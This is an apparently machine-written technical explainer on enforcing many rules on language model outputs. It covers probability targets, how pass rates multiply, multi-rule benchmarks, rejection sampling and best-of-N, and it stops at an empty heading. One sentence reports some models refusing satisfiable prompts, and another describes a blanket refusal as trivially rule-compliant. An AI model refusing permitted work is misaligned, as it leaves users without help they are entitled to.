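# Enforcing many behavioral constraints on language model outputs at inference time

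## What it means to impose many rules on a language model's output

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Whoever deploys one usually wants the text to follow rules. For example, a shop's customer-service assistant may have to stay under 150 words, answer in a fixed format, avoid naming competitors, keep a friendly tone and give no medical advice, all in the same answer. Training and careful prompting make the model more likely to follow such rules but do not guarantee it. Inference-time enforcement methods act while the trained model is generating text, or just after, without changing its parameters. They can often enforce a single rule easily, but enforcing many at once is harder because an answer fails if it breaks any one of them.

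### How a model assigns a probability to a whole answer

Language models work with chunks of text called tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, 2025). Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The standard loop, as *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) describes it, is to draw one token at random according to those probabilities, append it to the text, and repeat until the draw is a special end marker or the text reaches a maximum length. This process is called autoregressive generation, and the text produced up to some point is called a prefix.

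The loop also fixes a probability for every complete answer. Write $y = y_1 y_2 \dots y_n$ for an answer of $n$ tokens, the last being the end marker. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prefix before it:

$$p(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1}).$$

If the first token has probability 0.4, the second has probability 0.5 given the first, and the end marker then has probability 0.9, the two-token answer has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one only if generation eventually stops. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) note in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that forcing the end marker at a maximum length ensures this. Below, "the base model" means this distribution $p$ over complete answers to a given prompt, before any enforcement.

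Computing $p(y)$ for one answer is fast. Summing $p(y)$ over all answers with some property is usually infeasible, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Much of the difficulty of enforcing rules comes from this difference.

### Rules that code can check, and rules that need a judge

A rule is a condition that a complete answer either meets or breaks, and $k$ is the number of rules imposed together. Hard rules are those a short program can check exactly. IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, has hard rules on response length, keywords and output format, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) counts it among the benchmarks that use programmatic checks to make evaluation scalable and reproducible. Judged rules, such as "keep a friendly tone" and "give no medical advice", are those no program can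 reliably check, so in practice a second language model reads the answer and decides whether it meets the rule. *VerIF* (2025) compared ways of checking and found that code did better on hard rules, a model judge did better on judged rules, and a combination of the two performed much better overall.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent judges are by having three strong models judge the same answers against criteria such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. Any two judges agreed on 94–96% of the verdicts, but much of that agreement would arise by chance because about 90% of the criteria pass under any judge. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.53–0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Swapping one judge for another moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average, though it barely changed which models ranked highest. The result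 in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) is more reassuring, since its judge, which scored one rule at a time, reached an agreement of 0.82 with human annotators. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) describes the accuracy and stability of judges on individual rules as still underexplored, which seems fair given how far apart these results are.

Judging many rules at once is harder still. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested models built to classify text against written policies. Each model received several policies together, and a test item counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under all of them. The larger released model scored 46.3% and OpenAI's internal one 52.2%. Judging only whether an output breaks any rule is easier. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to do this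 for the behavior of AI agents, using policies of 1 to 100 rules. The model was correct 89.3% of the time on the paper's own test set, but 71.8% on an outside one. Because judges make such errors, a method that "guarantees" a judged rule guarantees only that the judge approves the output.

Rules also differ in when a violation can be detected. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. Once the text reads "north", adding "ern" breaks the rule immediately. A violation of a minimum length can't be confirmed until the answer ends. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) notes that some checks, like scanning code for errors, take little computation, while others, like running a simulation, take much more.

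Most tests of enforcement methods use hard rules. Lipkin and colleagues, for example, tested their method on database queries, molecules, planning goals, text patterns and JSON data. These results apply to rules about tone or advice only to the extent that the judge is reliable.

### The target distribution

Suppose the base model is good and the only complaint is that it sometimes breaks the rules. The natural wish is then to keep everything about it except the rule-breaking answers. In symbols, the target distribution is

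$$p^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ meets all } k \text{ rules}]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ meets all } k \text{ rules}].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so an answer that breaks any rule gets probability zero. Dividing by $Z$ makes the remaining probabilities sum to one. $Z$ is the joint pass rate, the probability that an answer from the base model meets every rule. A method is faithful if its outputs follow $p^*$, exactly or within a stated error.

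Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, use a toy case. A model writes five binary digits, with 0 and 1 equally likely each time, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The rule is that a string starting with 0 must contain only 0s. That leaves 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. The total probability of these valid strings is $Z = 17/32$, and the target gives each of them probability 1/17.

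The valid strings were equally likely before, and they stay equally likely. More generally, *AdapTrack* (2025) requires that the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid answers stay the same as in the base model. If one valid answer was three times as probable as another, it still is. The same formula works with graded scores in place of the 0-or-1 indicator. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) treats rule enforcement as a special case of reweighting a base model this way.

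Defining the target distribution $p^*$ does not provide a way to sample from it. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) explain that fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected examples, cannot produce $p^*$ exactly. It never pushes a token's probability to exactly zero, so every forbidden answer that was possible stays possible. They also prove that for some efficient base models and some easily checked rules, no efficient token-by-token model has the target distribution. This stronger result assumes the standard conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The proof uses a base model that writes a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, with a rule that the solution must be correct. An efficient model that matched the target would give positive probability only to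 solvable puzzles, so its probabilities could be used to determine quickly whether any given puzzle has a solution. The theorem concerns the worst case and gives little indication of how hard a typical set of rules is.

### One valid answer, or valid answers in the model's own proportions

Obeying the rules and following the target distribution are separate goals. For example, an assistant that answers every question with the same short, friendly refusal obeys rules against naming competitors, giving medical advice and exceeding 150 words. Kim and colleagues note that a model that always emits one fixed valid sequence trivially satisfies the rule, so they also require that the base model's distribution change as little as possible.

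Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, define the first goal as producing any valid string to which the base model gives non-zero probability, or reporting failure if none exists. They note that this is the easier task and is often all anyone needs. For example, a proof can be correct and code can perform its function even if the wording is improbable. But any valid string is enough only if the rules capture everything that matters about the answer.

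When the constraints don't fully define a good answer, a method also needs to preserve the base model's relative probabilities for the valid answers. For example, "under 150 words, no medical advice" doesn't require an answer to be helpful or true. Those probabilities reflect whatever the model has learned about helpfulness and truth, so a method that distorts them can return a valid but poor answer.

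Masking, a common shortcut, sets the probability of every rule-breaking next token to zero and rescales the rest. This ensures validity at each step but distorts the relative probabilities of whole answers. There is some evidence that this distortion reduces accuracy. On a standard test of turning questions into database queries, Parys and colleagues found that masking gave the right result 52.5% of the time, against 57.8% for their method, which preserves the relative probabilities. On the same kind of task, Loula and colleagues raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.7% by reweighting masked outputs toward the target distribution. The correction made no significant difference on another task, inferring a planning goal, and they call its gains modest overall compared with those from adding better checks.

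The other reason to care about proportions is diversity. Program fuzzing looks for bugs by feeding a program many inputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that the starting inputs must be valid, or the program rejects them, and varied enough to exercise different parts of the code. In an XML fuzzing test by Parys and colleagues, the fuzzer reached about 7,985 lines of code when it started with inputs from the faithful method, and about 7,115 with inputs from masking. With inputs from an approximate method that only moves toward the target, it reached 7,965, so getting close to the target was enough in this test.

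### Measuring how far two distributions differ

Claims about faithfulness need a measure of distance. The one that appears most often is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of a distribution $q$ from a distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The divergence of $q$ from $p$ is the average, over outputs drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under $q$ to its probability under $p$. In the five-digit example, each valid string has probability 1/17 under the target and 1/32 under the base model. The ratio is 32/17 for every valid string, so the divergence is log(32/17) ≈ 0.63, using natural logarithms.

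The same calculation works for any set of rules. The target multiplies the probability of every valid answer by the same factor $1/Z$, so $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = -\log Z$. Kim and colleagues show that the target has the smallest divergence from the base model of all distributions that never break a rule. Any method with perfect compliance must therefore diverge from the base model by at least $-\log Z$. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$, is infinite whenever the base model can break a rule, because the target gives rule-breaking answers probability zero.

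Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the five-digit example, both first digits can still lead to a valid string, so masking leaves each with probability 1/2. After a 0, masking forces four more 0s. It therefore produces 00000 with probability 1/2, while the target probability is 1/17. The total variation distance between masking and the target is 1/2 − 1/17 ≈ 0.44.

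The two measures behave differently when valid answers are rare. If the share of the base model's answers that pass falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the total variation distance between the base model and the target, $1 - Z$, stays close to 1, but the KL divergence rises from 6.9 to 20.7.

Nobody can compute either measure exactly for real models, because the sums run over all possible answers. Parys and colleagues use a proxy estimated from 100 samples per method, which stays above zero even for provably exact methods. Loula and colleagues estimate the divergence only up to an unknown constant that differs between problems, so they can compare methods within a problem but not across problems.

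### Units of cost

A method can look cheap in one unit and expensive in another, and papers do not agree on which to report.

- **Tokens generated** include all the text that a method produces and then throws away. They also include any reasoning before the answer: in tests by Xu and colleagues, switching on reasoning in two Qwen3.5 models raised the average response from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.
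- **Model forward passes** are runs of the neural network. Ordinary generation needs one per token. Botta and colleagues count the expected number of calls for a next token and call it oracle complexity.
- **Rule checks** cost almost nothing for a word count and a great deal for a judge, which is itself a language model. Checking every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 before each step multiplies whatever one check costs.
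- **Elapsed time** is what a user notices. It depends on hardware and on how much work can run in parallel.

Loula and colleagues ran computationally intensive checks during generation, but these rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, partly because many were needed only at natural boundaries such as the end of a line of code. Judges can require enough time and computation to affect the design of the whole system. OpenAI describes its policy-reading models as potentially slow and compute-intensive, and internally it uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content those models evaluate.

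### A running task

A single artificial task makes the methods easier to compare. Each answer has 20 blocks, such as sentences or fields in a form. Each block has its own rule, so $k = 20$, and whether a block meets its rule depends on that block alone. The base model breaks each rule independently with probability 0.1 in the mild case and 0.5 in the hard case, so the per-rule pass rate is 0.9 or 0.5.

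Those rates are plausible. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models and found an average per-rule pass rate of 90.6% for semantic criteria such as persona and scope, and 37.5% for a deliberately difficult set of format rules.

The rest of the task is idealized. Real rules often apply to the whole answer, as a word limit or a consistent tone does, so a violation can't be traced to a single block. Real rules also affect one another. A word limit is harder to meet when another rule demands more content, and some rules can't be combined at all. Xu and colleagues had to keep six of their format rules from appearing with any other, because each required the response to contain only its own output.

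## How pass rates multiply as rules are added

Two rules are independent if learning that an answer meets one of them does not change the probability that it meets the other. The probabilities of independent events multiply. If rule $i$ has pass rate $p_i$ and all $k$ rules are independent, the joint pass rate is

$$Z = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k,$$

or $p^k$ when every rule has the same pass rate $p$. In the mild case of the running task, with 20 rules at 0.9 each, $Z = 0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. In the hard case, $0.5^{20}$ is about one in a million.

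The simplest way to get a valid answer is to draw complete drafts until one passes. Let $E$ be the expected number of drafts. The process always draws at least one draft, and with probability $1-Z$ that draft fails and the process starts again. So $E = 1 + (1-Z)E$, which gives $E = 1/Z$. That is about 8 drafts in the mild case and about a million in the hard one. Unlucky runs take much longer than average. The first $n$ drafts all fail with probability $(1-Z)^n$, so a 95% chance of getting a valid answer requires 24 drafts in the mild case and about 3.1 million in the hard one.

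For independent rules, the KL divergence of the target distribution from the base model, $-\log Z$, becomes a sum:

$$-\log Z = (-\log p_1) + (-\log p_2) + \dots + (-\log p_k).$$

With base-2 logarithms, a rule that the model meets half the time adds one bit, and a rule with pass rate 0.9 adds 0.15 bits. Since $1/Z = 2^{-\log_2 Z}$, each extra bit doubles the expected number of drafts.

| Independent rules | Z at pass rate 0.9 | Bits | Drafts | Z at pass rate 0.5 | Bits | Drafts |
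|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1/32 | 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 3.0 | 8.2 | 1/1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

The bits are unavoidable for any method that always follows the rules, but the million drafts come only from testing whole answers. In the running task, a method that could redraw one block at a time would need two tries per block on average.

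Compounding also makes reliability on individual rules valuable. Cutting each rule's failure rate from 10% to 5% raises $Z$ for 20 rules from 0.12 to 0.36 and reduces the expected number of drafts from 8.2 to 2.8.

### When rules depend on one another

Without independence, the chain rule of probability still gives $Z$. Write $A_i$ for the event that an answer meets rule $i$. Then

$$Z = P(A_1)\, P(A_2 \mid A_1)\, P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2) \cdots P(A_k \mid A_1, \dots, A_{k-1}).$$

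Each factor is the pass rate of one rule among the answers that already meet all the rules before it. The product is the same whatever order the rules are in. The bits still add up, but each rule now contributes the negative logarithm of its own factor.

Positive dependence makes these factors larger than the plain pass rates. Suppose the 20 rules fall into five groups of four, and the rules in each group pass or fail together because they depend on the same feature of the text, such as its number of sentences. The 20 rules then act like five independent rules, and $Z$ is 0.59 in the mild case and 1/32 in the hard one.

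Conflict between rules makes the factors smaller. Suppose a model keeps an answer under 100 words half the time and covers six required topics half the time. If the two were independent, the joint pass rate would be 0.25. If only a tenth of the short answers cover all six topics, the joint pass rate is 0.05, and the expected number of drafts rises from 4 to 20. At the extreme, no text can meet both rules, as with "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". One factor is then zero, so $Z = 0$, the target distribution does not exist, and redrawing would never end.

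We can therefore infer little about $Z$ from per-rule pass rates alone. $Z$ is at most the lowest pass rate and at least one minus the sum of the failure rates. For 20 rules with pass rates of 0.9, the failure rates sum to 2, so $Z$ could be anything from 0 to 0.9. The lower bound becomes useful when failures are rare. If each of 20 rules fails at most 1% of the time, at least 80% of answers meet all of them, regardless of how the failures depend on each other.

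All these formulas hold the prompt fixed. But developers usually list the rules in the prompt, so each added rule also changes the base model's distribution and can make the model worse at following the existing rules.

### Averages over many prompts

Pass rates also differ between prompts, which makes the average number of drafts larger than 1 divided by the average pass rate. Suppose half the prompts are like the mild case and half like the hard one. The mild prompts need 8 drafts and the hard ones about a million, so the average is about 524,000. Dividing 1 by the average pass rate, which is about 0.06, gives only 16.

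This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The curve $1/Z$ bends upward, so prompts with a low $Z$ add more to the average than prompts with a high $Z$ take away. One impossible prompt makes the average infinite. Anyone who redraws therefore needs to cap the number of drafts, and the share of prompts solved within the cap is a more useful statistic than the mean.

### Measurements with 1 to 12 rules

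The most detailed measurement so far comes from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), which covers 15 models and 36 types of rule, such as exact word counts, forbidden letters, bullet lists and small logic puzzles. Code checked compliance with every rule. Each prompt asked for a text that met 1 to 12 randomly chosen rules, after a compatibility checker had discarded combinations that no text could satisfy. These made up about 82% of combinations at eight rules and 98% at twelve.

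With $k$ rules in the prompt, the average per-rule pass rate closely followed

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

Vasileva fitted this curve on prompts with up to eight rules, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve rules to within 0.2 percentage points on average. So as the list grows, the model gets slightly worse at every rule and also has more rules to fail. The share of prompts on which every rule was met fell much faster, from 70.7% with one rule to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. With eight rules, the average per-rule rate was still about 41%. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.5, met every rule on fewer than half of the prompts once there were seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

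Rules about structure, such as the number of words or paragraphs, lost twice as much of their single-rule pass rate with each added rule as rules about particular letters and words did. Models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time overall. They did worst on rules that required keeping count throughout the text, though they often came close. An answer of 48 words still fails a rule that requires exactly 50.

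These figures are limited evidence about $Z$ for two reasons. First, the models ran at temperature zero, a setting that picks the most probable token at each step, so each prompt gave essentially one answer. The 5.7% is a share of prompts, so $1/0.057 \approx 18$ does not estimate how many drafts a typical prompt needs. Second, part of the decline came from the limit on output length. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised the limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, because its reasoning had been using up the space for the answer.

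### Are the failures independent?

The headline figures do not fit Vasileva's conclusion that failures are nearly independent and that joint success is roughly the product of the per-rule rates. If eight independent rules each passed 41% of the time, all eight would pass only $0.41^8 \approx 0.08\%$ of the time. The measured rate is 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

Much of the gap comes from pooling the models. At eight rules, the per-rule rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80% for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, almost 20 times the pooled figure. GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that average, because $0.802^8$ is 17%, while the result for most of the other models is well below 1%.

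Differences in rule difficulty do not raise the figure in the same way. A prompt that happens to contain easy rules is more likely to succeed, but mixing easy and hard rules within a prompt lowers the product of their pass rates. These two effects cancel exactly if the rules are independent random draws. The compatibility checker made the combinations less random, which may account for some of what remains.

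The rest must come largely from dependence within answers. Vasileva measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of rules, separately for each model and number of rules. The mean was 0.067, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means two rules always pass or fail together. A weak correlation between every pair still adds up over eight rules. If all pairs share a correlation of 0.067, a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) raises the predicted average over the 15 language models from 1.5% to about 2.7%. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks both an exact sentence count and an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter.

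Some failures affected nearly all the rules at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed. Other models often left out the tags that marked the final answer, so the checker scored their reasoning text as well.

Vasileva's own comparison with independence is flawed because it multiplies pass rates averaged over prompts with different numbers of rules. With one rule, measured success exceeds the prediction by 26 points. A single rule can't depend on other rules, so the averaging must cause this gap. At twelve rules, only 1.4% of prompts succeeded, 1.0 point above the prediction. Vasileva reads this smaller gap as approximate independence, but it means the prediction was about 0.4%, less than a third of the measured rate.

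The product law can fit well for one model on one set of compatible rules. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites a test by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o, given ten rules, met 85% of them on average and all ten in 21% of its answers. If meeting each rule were independent of meeting the others, the rate for all ten would be $0.85^{10} \approx 20\%$. The product is thus a reasonable first estimate, but only if the rates come from the same model and kind of prompt. Pooled rates can make it wrong by a large factor.

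### Pairs of rules that interfere

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested directly for conflict between rules. They wrote 22 rules that code can check and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini random sets of 1 to 20, without removing rules that contradicted each other. With one rule, all three models complied about 96% of the time. With 20, the average per-rule pass rate was 60% for Sonnet, 43% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

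They then tested all 231 pairs, comparing how often a model met both rules with the product of its pass rates when each rule was alone in the prompt. Fifteen pairs are logically impossible to satisfy. Nine of these include a rule that the whole answer be valid JSON, a data format that doesn't allow headings or bullet points. Among the other 216 pairs, Sonnet did significantly worse than the product on 26. For example, it always wrote exactly five bullet points or included a section of assumptions when either was the only rule, but it never did both when given the two rules together.

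The paper reports this as about 12% of satisfiable pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. These figures are inconsistent because the interval excludes the estimate. The error is probably in the interval, since 26 of 216 is 12.0%. A standard calculation gives roughly 8% to 17%, though it treats the pairs as independent when many share a rule.

Some rules also made others easier to follow. Sonnet did significantly better than the product of the separate pass rates on 42 pairs and worse on 26. GPT-5-mini declined the most as lists grew, yet it had the fewest conflicting pairs. Anand and Chattaraj attribute the decline to conflicts in their summary, but this result suggests that the number of rules mattered more for the weakest model.

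Serious conflict in some pairs is compatible with the weak correlations Vasileva found, where only one pair fell below −0.05, because the two studies measure different things. Anand and Chattaraj test whether adding rule B to the prompt makes joint success less likely than expected from the single-rule rates. Vasileva tests whether two rules in the same prompt tend to fail in the same answers. If a model always obeys B and always drops A when it sees both, the conflict is total, but A's outcome never varies, so no correlation can appear. Vasileva had also removed the contradictory combinations beforehand.

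Models do behave this way when the conflict is unavoidable. Vasileva included impossible prompts, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". On prompts where a banned letter conflicted with required words, models kept the required words in at least 73% of cases and respected the ban in at most 7%. Someone who sees only the text may not notice that the model has dropped a rule, so it is worth checking the rules for contradictions before redrawing.

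### Longer lists and logically separate rules

Deployed prompts can contain far more than 20 rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on prompts with 10 to 160 rules, again checked by code. Five rules appeared in every prompt, including a word range, a number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. Each of the others required or banned a particular word. The table shows the share of answers that met every rule, out of 160 answers per model at each rule count.

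| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

At 120 and 160 rules, no model produced a fully valid answer, whether the rules were written as a list, a table or plain prose. Zero successes in 160 tries is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 2%, so these results do not rule out getting a valid answer by redrawing.

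The decline is steeper than multiplication alone would produce. Claude Sonnet 5 met all 10 rules in 93.8% of answers. At the same per-rule reliability, it would have met all 40 rules in $0.938^4 \approx 77\%$ of answers. It did so in only 24%, even though most of the added rules were the easier kind. Its reliability on individual rules must have dropped as the list grew, or its failures must have spread over more answers.

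Comparing these results with Vasileva's also shows that the number of rules alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Claude Sonnet 5 met 20 of Eliav's rules together three times out of four, while GPT-5.5 met seven of Vasileva's together less than half the time. The models were different, but so were the kinds of rules, and including a required word is much easier than writing an exact number of characters. Vasileva's estimate that models stop being reliable beyond five or six rules applies to the particular mix of rules in that test.

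Kutomanov made the rules as similar as possible. GPT-4o mini had to rewrite a meaningless text of common nouns by applying a list of replacement rules, such as changing "lake" to "stone". Every replacement has one correct result, and getting one right never makes another harder. The test covered 1 to 256 rules and 642,430 words to replace.

Even so, the model got worse as the list grew. Each doubling of the number of rules multiplied the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65, with the other conditions held constant. Kutomanov estimates that the model can handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, or 18 to 19 if every word in the text needs replacing. Far fewer whole answers would be correct, since if 37 replacements each succeeded independently 95% of the time, all of them would be right in only 15% of answers.

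The outcomes were not independent, though. In 33.6% of the answers, GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text by skipping or merging lines or stopping early, and Kutomanov counted every later replacement as a failure. Logically separate rules can therefore fail together, because they apply to the same text and a single mistake can ruin the rest of it. The model was much more likely to lose its place in longer texts, but the number of rules made no difference when text length and the share of words to replace were the same.

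### Redrawing the same prompt

Dependence between rules within an answer affects $Z$ for a given prompt, but it doesn't affect whether separate drafts are independent. If a program draws $N$ drafts separately from the same prompt with the same settings, the drafts are independent, and the chance that at least one passes is exactly $1-(1-Z)^N$. This formula can give the wrong answer if $Z$ is replaced with a pass rate averaged over different prompts.

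If every prompt in a set has a pass rate of $Z = 0.3$, five drafts solve 83% of the prompts. If 30% of the prompts always succeed and the rest always fail, the average pass rate is the same, but five drafts still solve only 30%. In the second case, a failed first draft shows that every later draft for that prompt will also fail. Repeated drafts therefore look correlated across the whole set, although they are independent for any single prompt.

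Real models fall between these extremes. Vasileva drew five answers per prompt from GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick and counted a prompt as solved if any of the five met every rule. The largest gains from redrawing were 22 to 24 percentage points, about two-fifths of the 51 to 54 points that independent redraws at the average pass rate would have given. Almost all the drafts differed in wording, so the models were producing new texts that broke the rules again.

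A simple mixture of prompts would produce the same result. If 53% of prompts had a pass rate of 57% and the others could never pass, the average would be 30%, and 52% of prompts would pass within five drafts. A hundred more drafts would add about one point. Vasileva's data do not reveal the actual mixture, but they show that the average pass rate is a poor guide to how much extra drafts will help.

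Asking a model to check and revise its own answer helped the least reliable models most. Joint success rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. Where revision or resampling worked, models could be given only one or two more rules to follow before joint success fell below 50%.

Telling the model to plan before writing did not help. With eight rules, the average per-rule pass rate was about 64% both with planning and in a control with the same token allowance. Raising the token allowance alone moved DeepSeek V4 Pro's 50% point from three rules to five.

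Anand and Chattaraj tried rewriting the prompt instead. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganize each list once, grouping related rules and stating which take priority in a conflict, then used the rewritten list for every query. For lists of 8 to 20 rules, this raised the average per-rule pass rate by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no significant change for Sonnet. With 20 rules, GPT-5-mini still broke about two-thirds of them.

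## Checking finished outputs: filters, redrawing and best-of-N

The simplest way to enforce rules is to let the model finish an answer and then check it. A filter blocks an answer that fails, and the user gets a refusal or a substitute. Rejection sampling throws the failed answer away and draws new ones from the same prompt until one passes. Best-of-N draws N answers, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. None of these methods needs access to the model's internals, and they work for any rule that can be checked on a complete text.

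A filter is enough when nearly every answer is acceptable. In the running task, it would block 88% of answers even in the mild case, so redrawing and best-of-N use more computation to generate further drafts.

### Redrawing is exactly faithful

Suppose the checks are exact and every draft comes independently from the base model $p$. Rejection sampling returns a particular valid answer $y$ on draft $i+1$ if the first $i$ drafts all fail, which has probability $(1-Z)^i$, and the next draft is $y$, which has probability $p(y)$. Adding up over all possible numbers of failures gives

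$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1-Z)^i\, p(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z} = p^*(y).$$

This is the target distribution. Kim and colleagues prove the same result. The argument holds for any number of rules, however they depend on one another, as long as $Z$ is not zero.

By the $1/Z$ law, redrawing takes an average of $1/Z$ drafts to produce one valid answer. Each draft in the running task has 20 blocks, so a valid answer takes about 164 blocks in the mild case and about 21 million in the hard one. If a block is a 20-token sentence, the hard case needs about 420 million tokens per valid answer.

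Stopping each draft at its first broken rule reduces the number of blocks generated. In the mild case, the average draft then ends after 8.8 blocks, and the total falls to about 72 blocks. In the hard case, the average draft ends after two blocks, and the total falls to 2.1 million. The output distribution stays the same because the program only cuts short drafts that would have failed. This works when a violation can be detected at the end of a block, but not for a rule such as a minimum length.

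Generating drafts in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the number of tokens. Returning whichever valid draft finishes first favors short answers. Numbering the drafts in advance and returning the valid one with the lowest number avoids this bias.

### The effect of a cap on attempts

Any real system stops after some number of drafts $N$. If it reports failure when none of them is valid, the answers it does return still follow the target exactly, because stopping the sum above after $N$ terms multiplies the probability of every valid answer by the same factor. A filter is the special case $N = 1$.

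If the system instead returns its last draft despite the violation, the total variation distance between its output distribution and the target is $(1-Z)^N$, the chance that every draft fails. Reducing this distance below 0.001 takes 54 drafts in the mild case and about 7.2 million in the hard one. With a cap of 54 drafts, only about one in 19,000 requests in the hard case would produce a draft that passes.

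A cap also changes which prompts get answers. If half the prompts are mild and half are hard, nearly all the accepted answers will be to mild prompts. Each answer is faithful for its own prompt, but a training set built from these answers will contain few hard prompts.

### Best-of-N

The score determines whether best-of-N is faithful. Suppose the score is the number of rules an answer meets, with ties broken at random. If at least one draft meets all 20 rules, best-of-N returns a random valid draft, which follows the target distribution. It differs from capped rejection sampling only when every draft fails, because it then returns the draft that meets the most rules. In the hard case, the best of 24 drafts typically meets 14 rules, while a single draft averages 10. This may be a good result for preferences that an answer can meet partially, but it is still a failure for strict rules.

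Usually, though, the score also ranks valid answers against each other, as a judge's rating of friendliness does, and then best-of-N is not faithful. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, both valid, and the judge rates one slightly higher. Best-of-8 returns the lower-rated answer only if all eight drafts are that answer, which happens on average once in 256 tries, while the target would return it half the time.

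The size of this distortion has a simple bound. Let $u$ be the probability that a fresh draft scores below a given answer. For drafts from the base model, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 if there are no ties. The best of $N$ drafts must beat the other $N-1$, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank $u$ by $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. Among those answers, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, so the divergence is

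$$\log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For 16 drafts this is 1.84, using natural logarithms. Ties and repeated answers can only reduce the divergence, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound for every $N$ and every prompt. With pass-or-fail scores, the formula can be far above the true divergence, because it keeps growing with $N$ while the true divergence never exceeds $-\log Z$, which is 2.1 in the mild case.

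The bound also limits how much best-of-N can achieve. Perfect compliance in the hard case requires a divergence of at least 20 bits, but the best of 1,024 drafts diverges by at most 8.6 bits, so no way of scoring the drafts could make best-of-N reliable in that case.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the analysis to other measures. Averaging over the base model's answers instead of the selected ones changes the bound to $N - 1 - \log N$, or 12.2 for 16 drafts. This bound is much larger because best-of-N nearly eliminates low-scoring answers that the base model often gives. The paper also analyzes how far best-of-N falls short of the policy with the highest average score for a given KL divergence. The first paper extends its bound to picking the best candidate one block at a time. According to that paper, this method generally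 reaches similar trade-offs with a tenth as many candidates.

### How errors in the checks compound

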